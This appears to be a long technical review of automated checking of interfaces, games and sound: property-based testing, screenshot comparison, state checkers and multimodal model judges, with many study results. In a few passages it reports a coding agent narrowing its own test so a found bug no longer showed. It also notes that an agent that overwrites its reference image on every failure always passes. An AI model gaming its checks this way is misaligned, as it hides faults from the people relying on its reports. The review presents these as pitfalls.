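Many properties of an interface concern what must eventually happen. Antithesis, a software testing company, gives the example that a loading spinner must eventually disappear. *Linear temporal logic* is a notation for such statements, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For example, □◇ menuEnabled means that, at every moment, the menu is enabled then or will be later. The logic is defined for runs that never end, but a test has to stop.

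Because a test run has to stop, it can't always both prove and disprove a property. A finite run can disprove "the finances page never appears before login" but can't prove it. Seeing the menu enabled proves "the menu will be enabled at some point", but a run where it stays disabled doesn't disprove the property, because the menu might be enabled just after the test stops. No finite run can prove or disprove □◇ menuEnabled, which means that at every point, the menu is enabled then or later.

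O'Connor and Wickström (2022), in *Quickstrom*, built a tool that tests web interfaces against properties of this kind by clicking and typing at random. It gives one of four verdicts: definitely true, definitely false, presumably true or presumably false. An earlier four-valued logic also had presumptive verdicts, but for □◇ menuEnabled its verdict depended on the last state of the run. If a menu switched on and off repeatedly and the test happened to stop while it was off, the result was a false alarm. Quickstrom lets the tester attach minimum lengths to the property:

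□₁₀₀ ◇₅ menuEnabled

The tool must now check at least 100 states, and from each one it must allow the menu at least five states to become enabled before presuming that it won't.

Quickstrom evaluates a property one state at a time. "Always φ" means "φ now, and always φ from the next state", and "eventually φ" means "φ now, or eventually φ from the next state". At each state the tool checks the part about now and carries the rest over to the next state. If what remains simplifies to true or false, the verdict is definite and the test stops. Otherwise the tool keeps performing actions until it has met the minimum lengths. It then presumes that an "always" with no violation so far is true and that an "eventually" not yet satisfied is false.

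The tester must also decide which actions are fair. In O'Connor and Wickström's example, a three-minute egg timer should eventually reach zero after someone starts it. Random clicking can stop and restart the timer faster than once a second, so it never counts down, but a tester might not call that a fault. They check this property without the stop action.

They then tested TodoMVC, a collection of to-do list applications built with different web frameworks to one English specification. They turned the specification into 300 lines of formal rules and found faults in 20 of 43 implementations, including all three of the project's reference versions in plain JavaScript. Mature implementations failed about as often (12 of 26) as those still under evaluation (8 of 17).

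Some of the faults would be hard to find by hand. In one application, if a user created an item, double-clicked it, erased its text and pressed Enter, the item seemed to disappear, but clicking "toggle all" brought it back.

The most common fault, found in four implementations, was that half-typed text disappeared when the user changed the filter or removed the last item. But the official specification doesn't say what should happen to that text when the filter changes. O'Connor and Wickström reasonably assumed that it should stay, so this finding depends partly on their judgement.

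Run length greatly affected how often Quickstrom found faults. With a minimum of 50 states, it could expose every fault in the study but found the more complicated ones only occasionally. With 100 states, it found the vast majority reliably, and a passing test took about 42 seconds. At that speed, the 3,000 runs needed for a one-in-a-thousand fault would take 35 hours run sequentially.

Wickström announced a successor called Bombadil, developed at Antithesis, in *There and Back Again* (2026). He has since used it with the agent Claude Code to find typos on his website, as he describes in *Catching Typos on My Website with Browser Testing* (2026). Bombadil explores the site at random and reports every word missing from its dictionaries as a violation, and Claude Code then sorts through the reports. This division of work makes sense because the strict rule produces many false alarms, and the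 agent can judge which words are really misspelled.

### Agents that write the properties

Thinking of properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason developers don't use the method more. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave the job to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1. Their prompt told the agent to read a Python module, propose properties the module should have according to its code or documentation, write Hypothesis tests and run them. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the fault was real. It wrote a bug report if it thought so and revised the test otherwise.

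The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages: 15 from Python's standard library, 15 other well-known packages and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 reports at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56 percent valid and 32 percent valid and worth sending to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that a model had given the highest possible score, 18 were valid.

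The 56 percent is probably too high for the full set, because the sample came from the 80 percent of reports that a model had scored highest. It is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42 to 70 percent, and the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Still, some of the bugs were serious. A function in an Amazon toolkit was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, but kept returning the first chunk. The agent found this by requiring that the chunks combine to form the original dictionary.

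Unclear intent is the one cause of false alarms that Maaz and colleagues discuss, though they don't break the false alarms down by cause. The web library requests has a class named LookupDict that builds on Python's ordinary dictionary, so the agent tested whether it behaves like one. It doesn't, and a maintainer had already said it isn't meant to. The agent also reported that a date library sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in the Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

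Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent prompt, lightly adapted and with the newer model Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. Of the 30 unsorted test failures they sampled, only nine were real bugs. The rest came from wrong expectations in the tests, some about behaviour that the documentation leaves open. Sorting made a large difference. In a separate, longer search, a model filtered the failures, and the researchers read the candidates they chose to report before filing 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109 of these, 65 of them new, and rejected three. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a test can't detect without a property.

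Two of their findings matter for an agent that checks its own work. Documentation stated the property in 78 percent of the tests, but a game built overnight has no documentation beyond the request and whatever the agent wrote down. The agent in the study also sometimes found a bug and then wrote a final test that missed it. While testing a function in PyTorch, a machine learning library, it reported a failure but then narrowed its generator, so the final test no longer produced the inputs that had caused the failure. An agent under pressure to finish a game could narrow its own test in the same way, and the test would then pass despite the bug. Naziri and colleagues recommend recording the inputs an agent excludes.

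*PropGen* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 12 Android apps that had no written specification. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, examines a screen, predicts what the app can do there and tries it. It then turns the result into a property with a precondition, a series of actions and an expected result. Human annotators judged 912 of the 985 properties valid, but a valid property can still be too strict. In a note-taking app, one property required that attaching a photo return the user to a page containing the word "Notes", and it raised a false alarm whenever the user had opened the note from the archive. The tool repaired 118 of 127 overly strict properties. After it relaxed the photo property, testing found a real bug in which the photo never appeared if the user had opened the audio recorder first.

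In all, the properties exposed 25 new bugs, only three of which existing tools could find in practice. The process wasn't fully automatic, because people decided which violations were real. When a tool derives properties from observed behaviour, it may also record faulty behaviour as the expected result if a feature never works.

Alternatively, a person can state the property in plain language and have a model translate it into code. *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (2026) reports that this was effective in a test on 124 properties. But without notes on what each button or field was for, the models often chose the wrong one, even when the rest of the code was right.

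### What the properties leave out

Property-based testing catches only faults that break a property somebody thought to state. The rule that the player is never inside a solid tile misses the platform game's original fault, where the character falls through a ledge, because a ledge that the character can jump up through can't count as solid. The rule also misses a character that falls so fast that it is above a floor tile in one frame and below it in the next, because it is never inside the tile when the test runs its check. Each fault needs its own property, and a tester who had foreseen the fault might well have avoided it.

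Properties can also be hard to check when a program's output shows too little. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie never reports how it has read a line. Cronie does have a limit of 1,000 settings, so the agent in Naziri and colleagues' study wrote that many, added the line in question, and checked for an error. An error would suggest that cronie had read the line as a setting, which put the file over the limit.

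Appearance is the largest gap in property-based testing. A tester can express some visual rules as properties, for example that the screen is never blank or that two buttons never overlap. O'Connor and Wickström note that Quickstrom can check some layout rules, but they designed it for behaviour. A formula for whether a page looks right is much harder to write. If the platform game drew its character upside down, the rule about solid tiles would still hold in every frame.

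## Reading the result from files, page structure and program state

Much of what makes a web page look right also exists as text or numbers. The browser stores the position of every button, a spreadsheet file contains the value of every cell, and a music program usually keeps a list of notes. A checker that reads these records can answer many questions about a picture or a sound without looking or listening. But every kind of record leaves something out, and the fault may be in what it omits.

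Suppose an agent builds an online shop where a grey layer dims the rest of the page while a dialog box asks for the customer's address. When the box closes, the code makes the layer fully transparent but leaves it in place. The Pay button underneath looks normal, but clicking it does nothing because the click lands on the invisible layer.

### Comparing screenshots

The most direct method is to compare a screenshot with a reference image, pixel by pixel. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, *visual regression testing*. A tool opens the page, usually in a browser that runs without a window, takes a screenshot and compares it with one taken before the code changed. The tool highlights the differences, and a developer decides whether each one is a fault or a deliberate change. If the change was deliberate, the new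 screenshot becomes the reference.

Comparing a screenshot with a reference image covers everything in the picture, including things nobody thought to test. In *Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts* (2019), a study of one mobile app, a screenshot test caught a missing element in a dropdown menu because its reference showed the entire menu. But *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026) calls the comparison "semantically blind" because it flags harmless differences, such as tiny rendering shifts and changes in edge smoothing, just as it flags real faults. The comparison also passes the shop page, because the covered button looks exactly like a working one.

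The *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, is closer to what people notice. It compares small patches of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern of light and dark:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two patches, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants c and d, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness values from 0 to 255, keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical patches score 1.

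The table applies the formula to four pixels that contain a faint edge, such as the outline of a text field:

| Patch | Brightness of the four pixels | Change in each pixel | SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 120, 120 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly brighter | 110, 110, 130, 130 | 10 | 0.996 |
| Edge gone | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 10 | 0.37 |

A pixel comparison gives the two altered patches the same difference from the original. SSIM falls only slightly with the extra brightness but drops sharply when the edge disappears. Without the edge, the means are equal and the covariance is zero, so SSIM is 58.5 / (100 + 58.5), or about 0.37.

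Tools usually average SSIM over the whole image, which can hide a small fault. If a 32-by-32-pixel icon disappears from a plain part of a 1,280-by-800 screenshot, the average is still about 0.998. A checker should therefore look at the lowest local scores too. These would still miss the covered button, because every local score there is 1.

### Who approved the reference?

Both methods only measure whether a picture has changed. *Machine Learning and Evolutionary Computing for GUI-based Regression Testing* (2018) acknowledges that comparing versions can leave old bugs undiscovered, so a reference image is an oracle only if someone has judged it correct.

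If an agent saves its first screenshot of the platform game as the reference, and the character is upside down in it, every later version with an upside-down character will pass, and correcting the character will cause a false alarm. The same problem returns whenever the reference changes. An agent that replaces the reference each time a comparison fails will always pass, whatever it has done to the page.

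### Making the picture repeatable

Comparison also requires the program to produce the same picture each time, which games often don't do. *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (2022) gives the example of a viking who should be carrying a log on his shoulders. A deliberately introduced bug removed the log, but the game's ordinary randomness changed the screenshot more than the bug did.

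A test can remove most of this variation by controlling four things:

- **Random seeds.** A random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same sequence, so the same enemies appear in the same places.
- **Fonts.** If a font is missing or hasn't loaded yet, the browser substitutes another, whose letters may have different widths and push text onto a new line. The test should supply the fonts and wait for them.
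- **Clocks.** Dates, countdowns and animations depend on the time, so the test should replace the real clock with one that it sets itself.
- **Frame steps.** Many games move everything according to the time since the last frame, which varies with how busy the computer is. The test should make every frame the same length.

Frame length can change what happens in a game as well as how it looks. Suppose a character jumps at 600 pixels per second and gravity reduces that speed by 1,800 pixels per second every second. If the game updates the speed and then the position once per frame, the jump reaches 95 pixels at 60 frames a second but only 90 at 30 frames a second. On a slow computer, the character can't reach a ledge 93 pixels up. Using a constant frame length in the test makes the result repeatable but hides this fault from the checker. It is better to make the frame length constant in the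 game itself.

Testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) attributes some flakiness on web pages to the unpredictable delay between an action and the page's update, because a test that checks too early fails although nothing is wrong. Even if each of 200 screenshot tests has only a 1 percent chance of failing falsely, a run has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

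Repeating a failed test helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and the mobile app study repeated failed tests up to ten times. But a harness shouldn't accept the work just because one attempt passes. If a real fault makes a test fail half the time, ten attempts will almost certainly include a pass.

### Page elements and their layout

A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements, such as headings, fields and buttons, and then computes each element's position, size, colour and font. A checker can read all of this and confirm, for example, that the Pay button exists, is enabled, is 120 pixels wide and doesn't overlap the Cancel button. Small rendering differences don't affect such checks. In *Visual Testing of GUIs by Abstraction*, Kraus, Rößler and Sulzmann (2020) use structural relations within an interface to pick out the changes that matter to a user, and report that their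 method reliably detected changes in web pages.

Tests that read the tree can also raise false alarms. They find elements by their names or positions in it, so a redesign can make a test fail even though the page still works. The tree reveals little about what is inside a picture. Browser games often draw everything into a single element called a canvas, so the tree contains the canvas but not the character, the ledges or the coins.

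The shop page passes a simple check of the tree, because the Pay button is there and enabled. The layout data shows that the leftover layer's rectangle covers the button. Some transparent layers let clicks through, though, so overlap alone doesn't prove that the button is blocked. A better check uses the browser's built-in function for finding the top element at a given point. If the function returns the layer for the centre of the button, a click there won't reach the button. A scripted click can also mislead the checker, because a script can send the event straight to the button, which bypasses the layer and makes the broken button appear to work.

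### Exported files and real renders

Many programs produce a file that matters more than what appears on the screen. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue in *CLI-Anything* that agents should build and check such work through files and commands where they can. A diagram is stored as structured text, a slide deck is a package of files, and a video project is a list of clips with times. They reason that if a program can inspect the result, it can often construct it too, without clicking through an interface designed for people.

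Yang and colleagues' system gives existing applications a command-line interface for agents. For the 3D program Blender, an agent's commands edit a text description of the scene. The system turns this description into a script, runs Blender without opening its window, and checks that the run produced an image. Yang and colleagues insist on using the real application because a simplified imitation may handle fonts, lights or filters differently.

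Yang and colleagues also describe ways this can go wrong. An application may finish with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, without producing anything useful. A person would notice that an exported picture is blank, but an agent may see only the file name and the exit code. An effect can also be present in the project file but missing from the exported file. The checker therefore has to open the exported file and examine its format, pixels, duration or sound. A valid file may still contain an ugly picture, and they accept that some creative decisions need visual judgement.

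A file can also mislead a checker about whether the shop works. If the checker calls the code that writes the receipt, it gets a perfect receipt, although no customer could have obtained one. It can find the fault by clicking at the button's position on the screen and waiting for the receipt, because no file appears.

Yang and colleagues' catalogue contains 83 command-line tools, 18 of them from third parties. They report how often agents call these tools, but not how often agents complete tasks with them. The best available measurement of task completion comes from a separate project that reads program state.

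### Program state

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 33 desktop applications with a program that reads its state. Depending on the application, the program might query a database, use the browser's debugging connection or parse a saved file. The paper's 1,000 tasks have about seven such checks each. To test the checkers, people also judged the finished work on 120 tasks. The state checkers agreed with them on 113, while a language model that examined screenshots and a record of the agent's actions agreed on 95.

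In one example that explains much of the gap, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words into one. The screenshot looked almost right, but the file showed exactly what each cell contained.

State checkers can also be wrong. In the photo program darktable, an agent correctly tagged three pictures, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. Wei and colleagues looked for such errors by running 450 simple tasks and comparing the checkers' verdicts with a model's. They traced 76 disagreements to errors in the checkers, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them. On the 120 tasks that people had judged, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2 to 94.1 percent, compared with 79 percent for the model judge.

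The comparison favours state checkers somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check. For instance, a diagram's file may contain an arrow and two boxes without showing whether the arrow visibly connects them.

They also compared controlling applications through the command line and through the screen, on 343 tasks that suited both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 67.2 percent of the tasks when it used the command line with help from CLI-Anything, and on 73.0 percent when it used the screen. It took 141 seconds per task with the command line and 622 with the screen. The agent could also write its own scripts, so the command-line results reflect that approach in general more than CLI-Anything in particular.

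The state of a game may exist only while the game is running. For the card game *Slay the Spire II*, Yang and colleagues added a small program inside the game that reads the cards, the enemies and the current screen, and outputs them as text. An agent that writes its own game can build in such access from the start. It could then read the platform game's collision switch directly, although it would still have to make the character jump first. In the shop, the checker would find no order after a click at the button's position, but it couldn't tell why from the state of the order.

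### Sound

Sound is the hardest output to check this way. A recording contains everything a listener will hear, but two recordings that sound identical can differ in nearly every number in the file, for example if one starts a millisecond later. Checkers therefore use note data or measurements of the recording.

*Note data* lists the notes to be played. The common MIDI format records each note's pitch, its start and end, and how hard the player struck it. A program can use this data to check that a melody stays in key or that a bass line has four notes in every bar. In one of Wei and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to arrange a piano piece for four instruments in the notation program MuseScore. The checks they list include the number of parts, a minimum of 52 notes and the loudness markings. None of these compares pitches, so a viola part full of wrong notes could pass, though another check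 could read the pitches from the same file. No check on note data can detect a muted instrument or a crackling loudspeaker effect, because the data contains instructions and no sound.

Loudness measurements catch some of these faults. A silent recording has a level of zero, and long runs of samples at the maximum value suggest distortion. But loudness alone can't distinguish a jump noise from a burst of static at the same level. Timing is also easy to measure. If the platform game's jump noise comes half a second late, it starts 22,050 samples after the key press at the usual rate of 44,100 samples a second.

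A *spectrogram* divides a recording into short windows and measures the energy at each frequency. A checker can use it to confirm that a synthesizer produces 440 hertz for the A above middle C, or to find an unwanted hum. Short windows give precise timing but imprecise pitch. With 2,048 samples per window, the frequency bands are about 21.5 hertz apart, so a low A at 110 hertz and the next note up, at 116.5 hertz, fall into the same band. Windows four times as long separate the two notes, but each window lasts almost a fifth of a second and blurs fast notes together. A spectrogram doesn't establish whether a melody is dull or a mix sounds muddy.

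People still fill this gap by listening. In *Case Studies and Reflections on Agentic Software Engineering for Rapid Development*, Yee-King (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex recreate Music Mouse, a 1980s music program. He connected the result to a tool that displayed its note data and to a synthesizer to hear it, then told Codex what to improve. He had a reasonable version of the core program after about 50 minutes.

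### Can a model listen instead?

Models that accept audio interpret music much more accurately from note data than from audio. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) tested whether models could name the type of a chord. Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98 percent of the time from note data and 48 percent from audio, where guessing would give 25 percent. It was far more accurate from audio when recognising a melody in a different key, at 95 percent.

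Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, shows a similar gap. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) asked it the same questions about choral pieces presented as text notation, images of the score or audio. It answered 75 percent correctly from text notation, 35 percent from images and 31 percent from audio, with 20 percent expected by chance. Part of the gap may come from the test, since some questions named a voice that a listener might not be able to pick out of the mixed recording.

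AI models struggle even with basic properties of sound. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on pitch, loudness, tempo and nine other attributes, using questions with two possible answers. People averaged 91 percent and the best model 72 percent, while about half the systems scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. No model scored above 75 percent on loudness, which a few lines of code can measure. The study also examined the part of eight models that first processes the audio. This part often contained the necessary information, but the rest of the model failed to use it, so better training may fix some of these errors.

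Judging quality is less reliable still, at least for the open models tested so far. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five of them on 2,748 clips. The best model's ratings of musical quality had a correlation of 0.31 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.61 between a single expert's ratings and those of the other experts. When the models heard two clips and then the same clips in reverse order, the four smaller models chose the same position both times in 69 to 99 percent of pairs. Rewording the question could affect the results as much as changing the model. Agreement with experts was higher on a second collection of songs, from 0.27 to 0.67, so a model's score on one kind of music may not carry over to another.

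Speech seems easier for models to judge than music. *CoTTAGE* (2026) cites earlier studies in which audio models judged speech quality effectively. In *AudioCapBench* (2026), 13 models described recordings of speech, music and other sounds, and all did worst on music.

Measurements help a model judge video and sound. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge generated videos, for example whether a sound became muffled when a door closed. With tools that measured loudness, pitch, echo and timing, its agreement with human raters rose from 71.6 to 78.7 percent. The largest gain was on whether the sound itself was physically plausible, from 61.6 to 76.8 percent. An agent checking the platform game could likewise use code to measure when the jump noise starts and how loud it is, and ask a model only whether it sounds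 like a jump.

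## Judging screenshots and video with multimodal models

Some faults, such as an upside-down character in the platform game, don't show up in a file or in the program's state. An agent can try to catch these by showing the picture to a multimodal model and asking about it. Researchers have tested this mostly on game images and phone screens, and found that false alarms are as big a problem as missed faults.

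### What the judge receives and returns

A harness sends the judge one or more images and a written question. The question may be open ("Does this image contain a glitch?") or specific ("Is the character standing on the ledge?"). It may also be a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge marks one at a time. The harness can add a reference image that shows how the scene should look. Without a reference image or a detailed question, the judge relies on its own knowledge of what games and web pages usually look like, which Mughal and Bilal consider the least anchored source of authority.

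*VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025) has nine kinds of testing task, with images and videos from more than 800 games. In the glitch task, the model gets one image and a blank form with fields for its reasoning and verdict. A program reads the verdict, and the researchers disregard any answer that doesn't follow the format.

An agent can learn little about what to repair from a verdict on a whole image. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks the model to draw a box around each faulty element, name the kind of fault and give a short reason. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the faulty element is at least half the total area the two cover. For a button of 120 by 40 pixels, a box that extends 10 pixels beyond it on every side passes (4,800 / 8,400 = 0.57), and one that extends 15 pixels beyond it fails (4,800 / 10,500 = 0.46).

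### What gets lost on the way to the judge

Many models shrink large images before processing them. If a screenshot 2,560 pixels wide is shrunk to half that width, a one-pixel gap between two letters shrinks to half a pixel and blurs. If the agent knows which part of the screenshot matters, it can avoid this by cropping to that part and sending it at full size.

Multimodal models have trouble with small details. Some of the faults in ScreenProof are labels whose letters touch. In the mildest version, the letters are closer together by 8 percent of the font size, or about 1.3 pixels in 16-pixel text. Gemini 4 Argon found 3 percent of these mildest faults, and gpt-6.1-sol found 9 percent. The study doesn't establish how many of the misses come from shrinking the screenshots.

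Video loses more information than screenshots do when it is given to a model. Most of the models that Taesiri and colleagues tested couldn't take video directly, so they sent the commercial ones one frame per second and some open models only five frames per video. They checked a sample of the faulty videos and found the glitch still clearly visible at one frame per second in 95 percent of them.

Faults in the platform game can be much shorter. With the jump speed and gravity from the earlier example, a jump lasts two thirds of a second. At one frame per second, a third of jumps would fall entirely between two frames, and no jump would appear in more than one. A flicker that lasts a tenth of a second would have a 10 percent chance of appearing in a frame.

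A harness can extract *keyframes* instead of sampling at fixed times. These are the complete pictures that a video file stores at intervals and often where the scene changes sharply. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models*, tried this on 247 videos of visible bugs in a first-person shooter. Keyframes made up only 1.9 percent of the frames but captured the bug in 98.8 percent of the videos. The researchers had first re-encoded the videos with consistent settings; keyframes from the original files captured the bug in only 66 percent. Keyframes are also more likely to capture faults that change the picture abruptly than faults such as a drop in frame rate, which often produces no new keyframe.

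### Game images, 2025 to July 2026

*Recall* is the share of faulty images that a judge flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged images that are faulty. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good images that the judge flags.

GPT-4o did best on the 1,000 images in VideoGameQA-Bench's glitch task, with an accuracy of 82.8 percent. The best model on an earlier benchmark had reached 57.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on video, with 78.1 percent. Results were much worse when the answer depended on details, such as which way a character was facing or what a chart in a menu showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best model, but it correctly answered only 53 percent of such questions about scenes and 40 percent about interfaces. Another task required models to compare two screenshots of a scene while ignoring permitted changes such as the weather. A model that could do this would fix the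 main weakness of pixel comparison, but the best one, o4-mini, scored 45.2 percent.

Lu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o the same glitch question about 100 images from the industrial testing of their shooter, half of them with known bugs. Its accuracy was 46 percent, no better than guessing. The reported scores imply that it flagged about 29 of the 50 faulty images and 33 of the 50 good ones. The researchers note that the benchmark uses public images, which mostly show obvious glitches, while testers often deal with subtle ones. The sample is small and comes from one game, but chance alone can't explain a drop this large.

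A later, larger study, *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, March 2026), used 41 hours of recordings from automated test runs of the same kind of game. gpt-4.1-mini judged all 19,738 keyframes with a precision of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.72, averaged over the recordings. It flagged 2,002 frames, which a person can review far more easily than the 4.3 million frames in the full recordings.

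But when the researchers sorted 1,000 of the detections by type, 46.8 percent were error messages that the test system had printed on the screen, which ordinary text recognition could find. The researchers also don't report recall. The model probably missed many faulty frames, because a 28 percent error rate on 19,738 frames would mean about 5,500 wrong verdicts, and only about a thousand were false alarms. One person labelled all the frames, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

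A reference image can help a model spot glitches that it misses in a single frame. Yu, Wiens and colleagues built the benchmark *RefGlitch-Bench* (April 2026) by planting five kinds of glitch in an open-source shooting game. They paired 1,000 test frames, half of them faulty, with nearby frames that people had confirmed to be good. In one pair, the test frame shows a robot with a missing arm. GPT-5 found nothing wrong with that frame on its own but reported the missing arm when it also had the reference.

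Over the whole set, a correct reference raised GPT-5's recall from 0.34 to 0.64 and barely changed its precision. It raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's recall from 0.61 to 0.98, but also raised its false-alarm rate from about 26 to 71 percent, perhaps because the model mistook harmless differences between the two frames for faults. Gemini's accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent. The three smaller open models did worse with references from an unrelated game than with no reference.

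As with saved screenshots, the reliability of comparing a frame with a reference depends on who approved the reference, and an agent rarely has a confirmed one for every frame. The best automatic method Yu and colleagues tried was to use the most recent frame the model had judged good, which gave GPT-5 a recall of 0.48. On real gameplay videos, a third of the references chosen this way contained a glitch. The judge flagged 84 percent of good frames when the reference was faulty, compared with 58 percent when it was good.

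*Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models on detecting *clipping*, where solid objects pass into each other. A program explored a game level in which the researchers had switched collisions off for some objects, and the game engine labelled the frames. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best, with GPT-5.5 somewhat behind. Gemini's accuracy was 85.0 percent when the frames without clipping were plainly fine, 71.6 percent when they were chosen at random, and 60.7 percent when they were ambiguous, for example because the character stood close to a wall. All six models lost precision on the ambiguous frames, apparently because they treated closeness as evidence of clipping. Some of these frames are also hard for people to judge.

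### Layout faults on phone screens

Judges do no better on interface layout. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,759 Chinese-language app pages that design experts had annotated. It scored the models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). They averaged about 20 percent on text that overflows its space, 31 percent on overlapping containers and 11 percent on text that is inconsistent between screens.

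ScreenProof, from November 2026, tests much newer models. Sun and colleagues planted faults by changing a page's code, so they knew exactly which element was wrong. They gave the judges only the resulting screenshot. The main test has 2,765 phone screens, 607 of them good. In the table, "general faults" include overlaps, faint text and missing images. "Mismatched elements" clash with the rest of their page, such as a single sharp-cornered button among round ones. ProofJudge is a small model the researchers trained on pages with planted faults.

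| Judge | Good real screens flagged | Good generated screens flagged | General faults found | Mismatched elements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% |

No judge found most of the faults in both groups, and the general-purpose model that found the most faults also flagged most of the good screens. Results varied widely by type of fault. In a separate test of text layout, Gemini 4 Argon found 86 percent of words broken in the middle but only 22 percent of paragraphs that left one word or character alone on the last line. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrongly labelled, but leaving them out hardly changed the scores.

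The task is easier if the judge only has to decide whether a screen is faulty. Gemini 4 Argon classified 84 percent of 600 real Android screens correctly in a test using OwlEye, an older benchmark. Half of the screens had display faults. The model caught about 96 percent of the faulty screens but also flagged 28 percent of the normal ones.

The evidence on games is more out of date. The newest models in the clipping study are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the study of long recordings used only OpenAI's "mini" models. Current models may well do better on games, but the results on phone screens give little reason to expect that they no longer raise false alarms.

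### When most screens are good

Many of these tests use equal numbers of faulty and good images. In an agent's own work, most screens may be fine, so a larger share of the judge's alarms would be false. Suppose an agent captures 1,000 screens, 10 of them faulty, and its judge catches 80 percent of the faulty screens and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. The judge would flag 8 faulty screens and 99 good ones, so about 7 percent of the screens it flags would be faulty. On a test with equal numbers of faulty and good screens, that share would be 89 percent.

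If p is the share of screens that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

Half of the alarms in this example would be real if the false-alarm rate f were about 0.8 percent. The lowest false-alarm rate among the general-purpose commercial models in ScreenProof is 18 percent. On randomly chosen game frames, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 82 percent recall and a 39 percent false-alarm rate, which would give 8 real alarms and 384 false ones in this example.

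*Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps* (2026) reports a similarly large number of false alarms from an older model, GPT-4o. When it was used to find display bugs caused by phone settings, it reported 24 real bugs and 249 false ones. In one false alarm from the study, a model reported that an app had failed to adapt to the dark theme, but the screen was blank because the user had no events or tasks.

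A second judge can review the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 6 real alarms and 10 false ones out of the 107. Two general-purpose models may not be independent enough. In the study of long recordings, having gpt-5-mini review gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts raised precision only from 0.50 to 0.55, and other reviewers lowered it slightly.

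Adding a differently trained judge helped much more. When Sun and colleagues showed gpt-6.1-sol only the screens that ProofJudge had flagged, the share of good generated screens wrongly flagged fell from 36 to 4 percent. If the two judges' mistakes had been fully independent, it would have fallen to about 3 percent. However, the share of faults found also fell, from 37 to 28 percent.

An agent that acts on false alarms can also damage good work. Sun and colleagues gave gpt-6.1-sol the code and screenshots of 85 pages with one mismatched element each and 40 good pages. When they told it to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page, it repaired 95 percent of the faults but changed 12 percent of the good pages. When they gave it Gemini 4 Argon's findings and told it to fix only the reported problems that were real, it repaired only 55 percent of the faults, because wrong findings kept it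 from the real ones, and changed 15 percent of the good pages. The faults were simple, and the correct value was visible elsewhere on the page, so a judge's findings might be more useful on harder faults.

### Open and specific questions

Rewording a question can change a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Taesiri and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with ten wordings of their open-ended question about glitches, and its accuracy ranged from 73.8 to 83.6 percent.

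Celemin and colleagues compared an open question about any visual anomaly, a question specifically about clipping, and a longer version with examples and information about the game. The table gives the percentage of faulty frames that each model caught, then the percentage of good frames that it wrongly flagged. The second percentage is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

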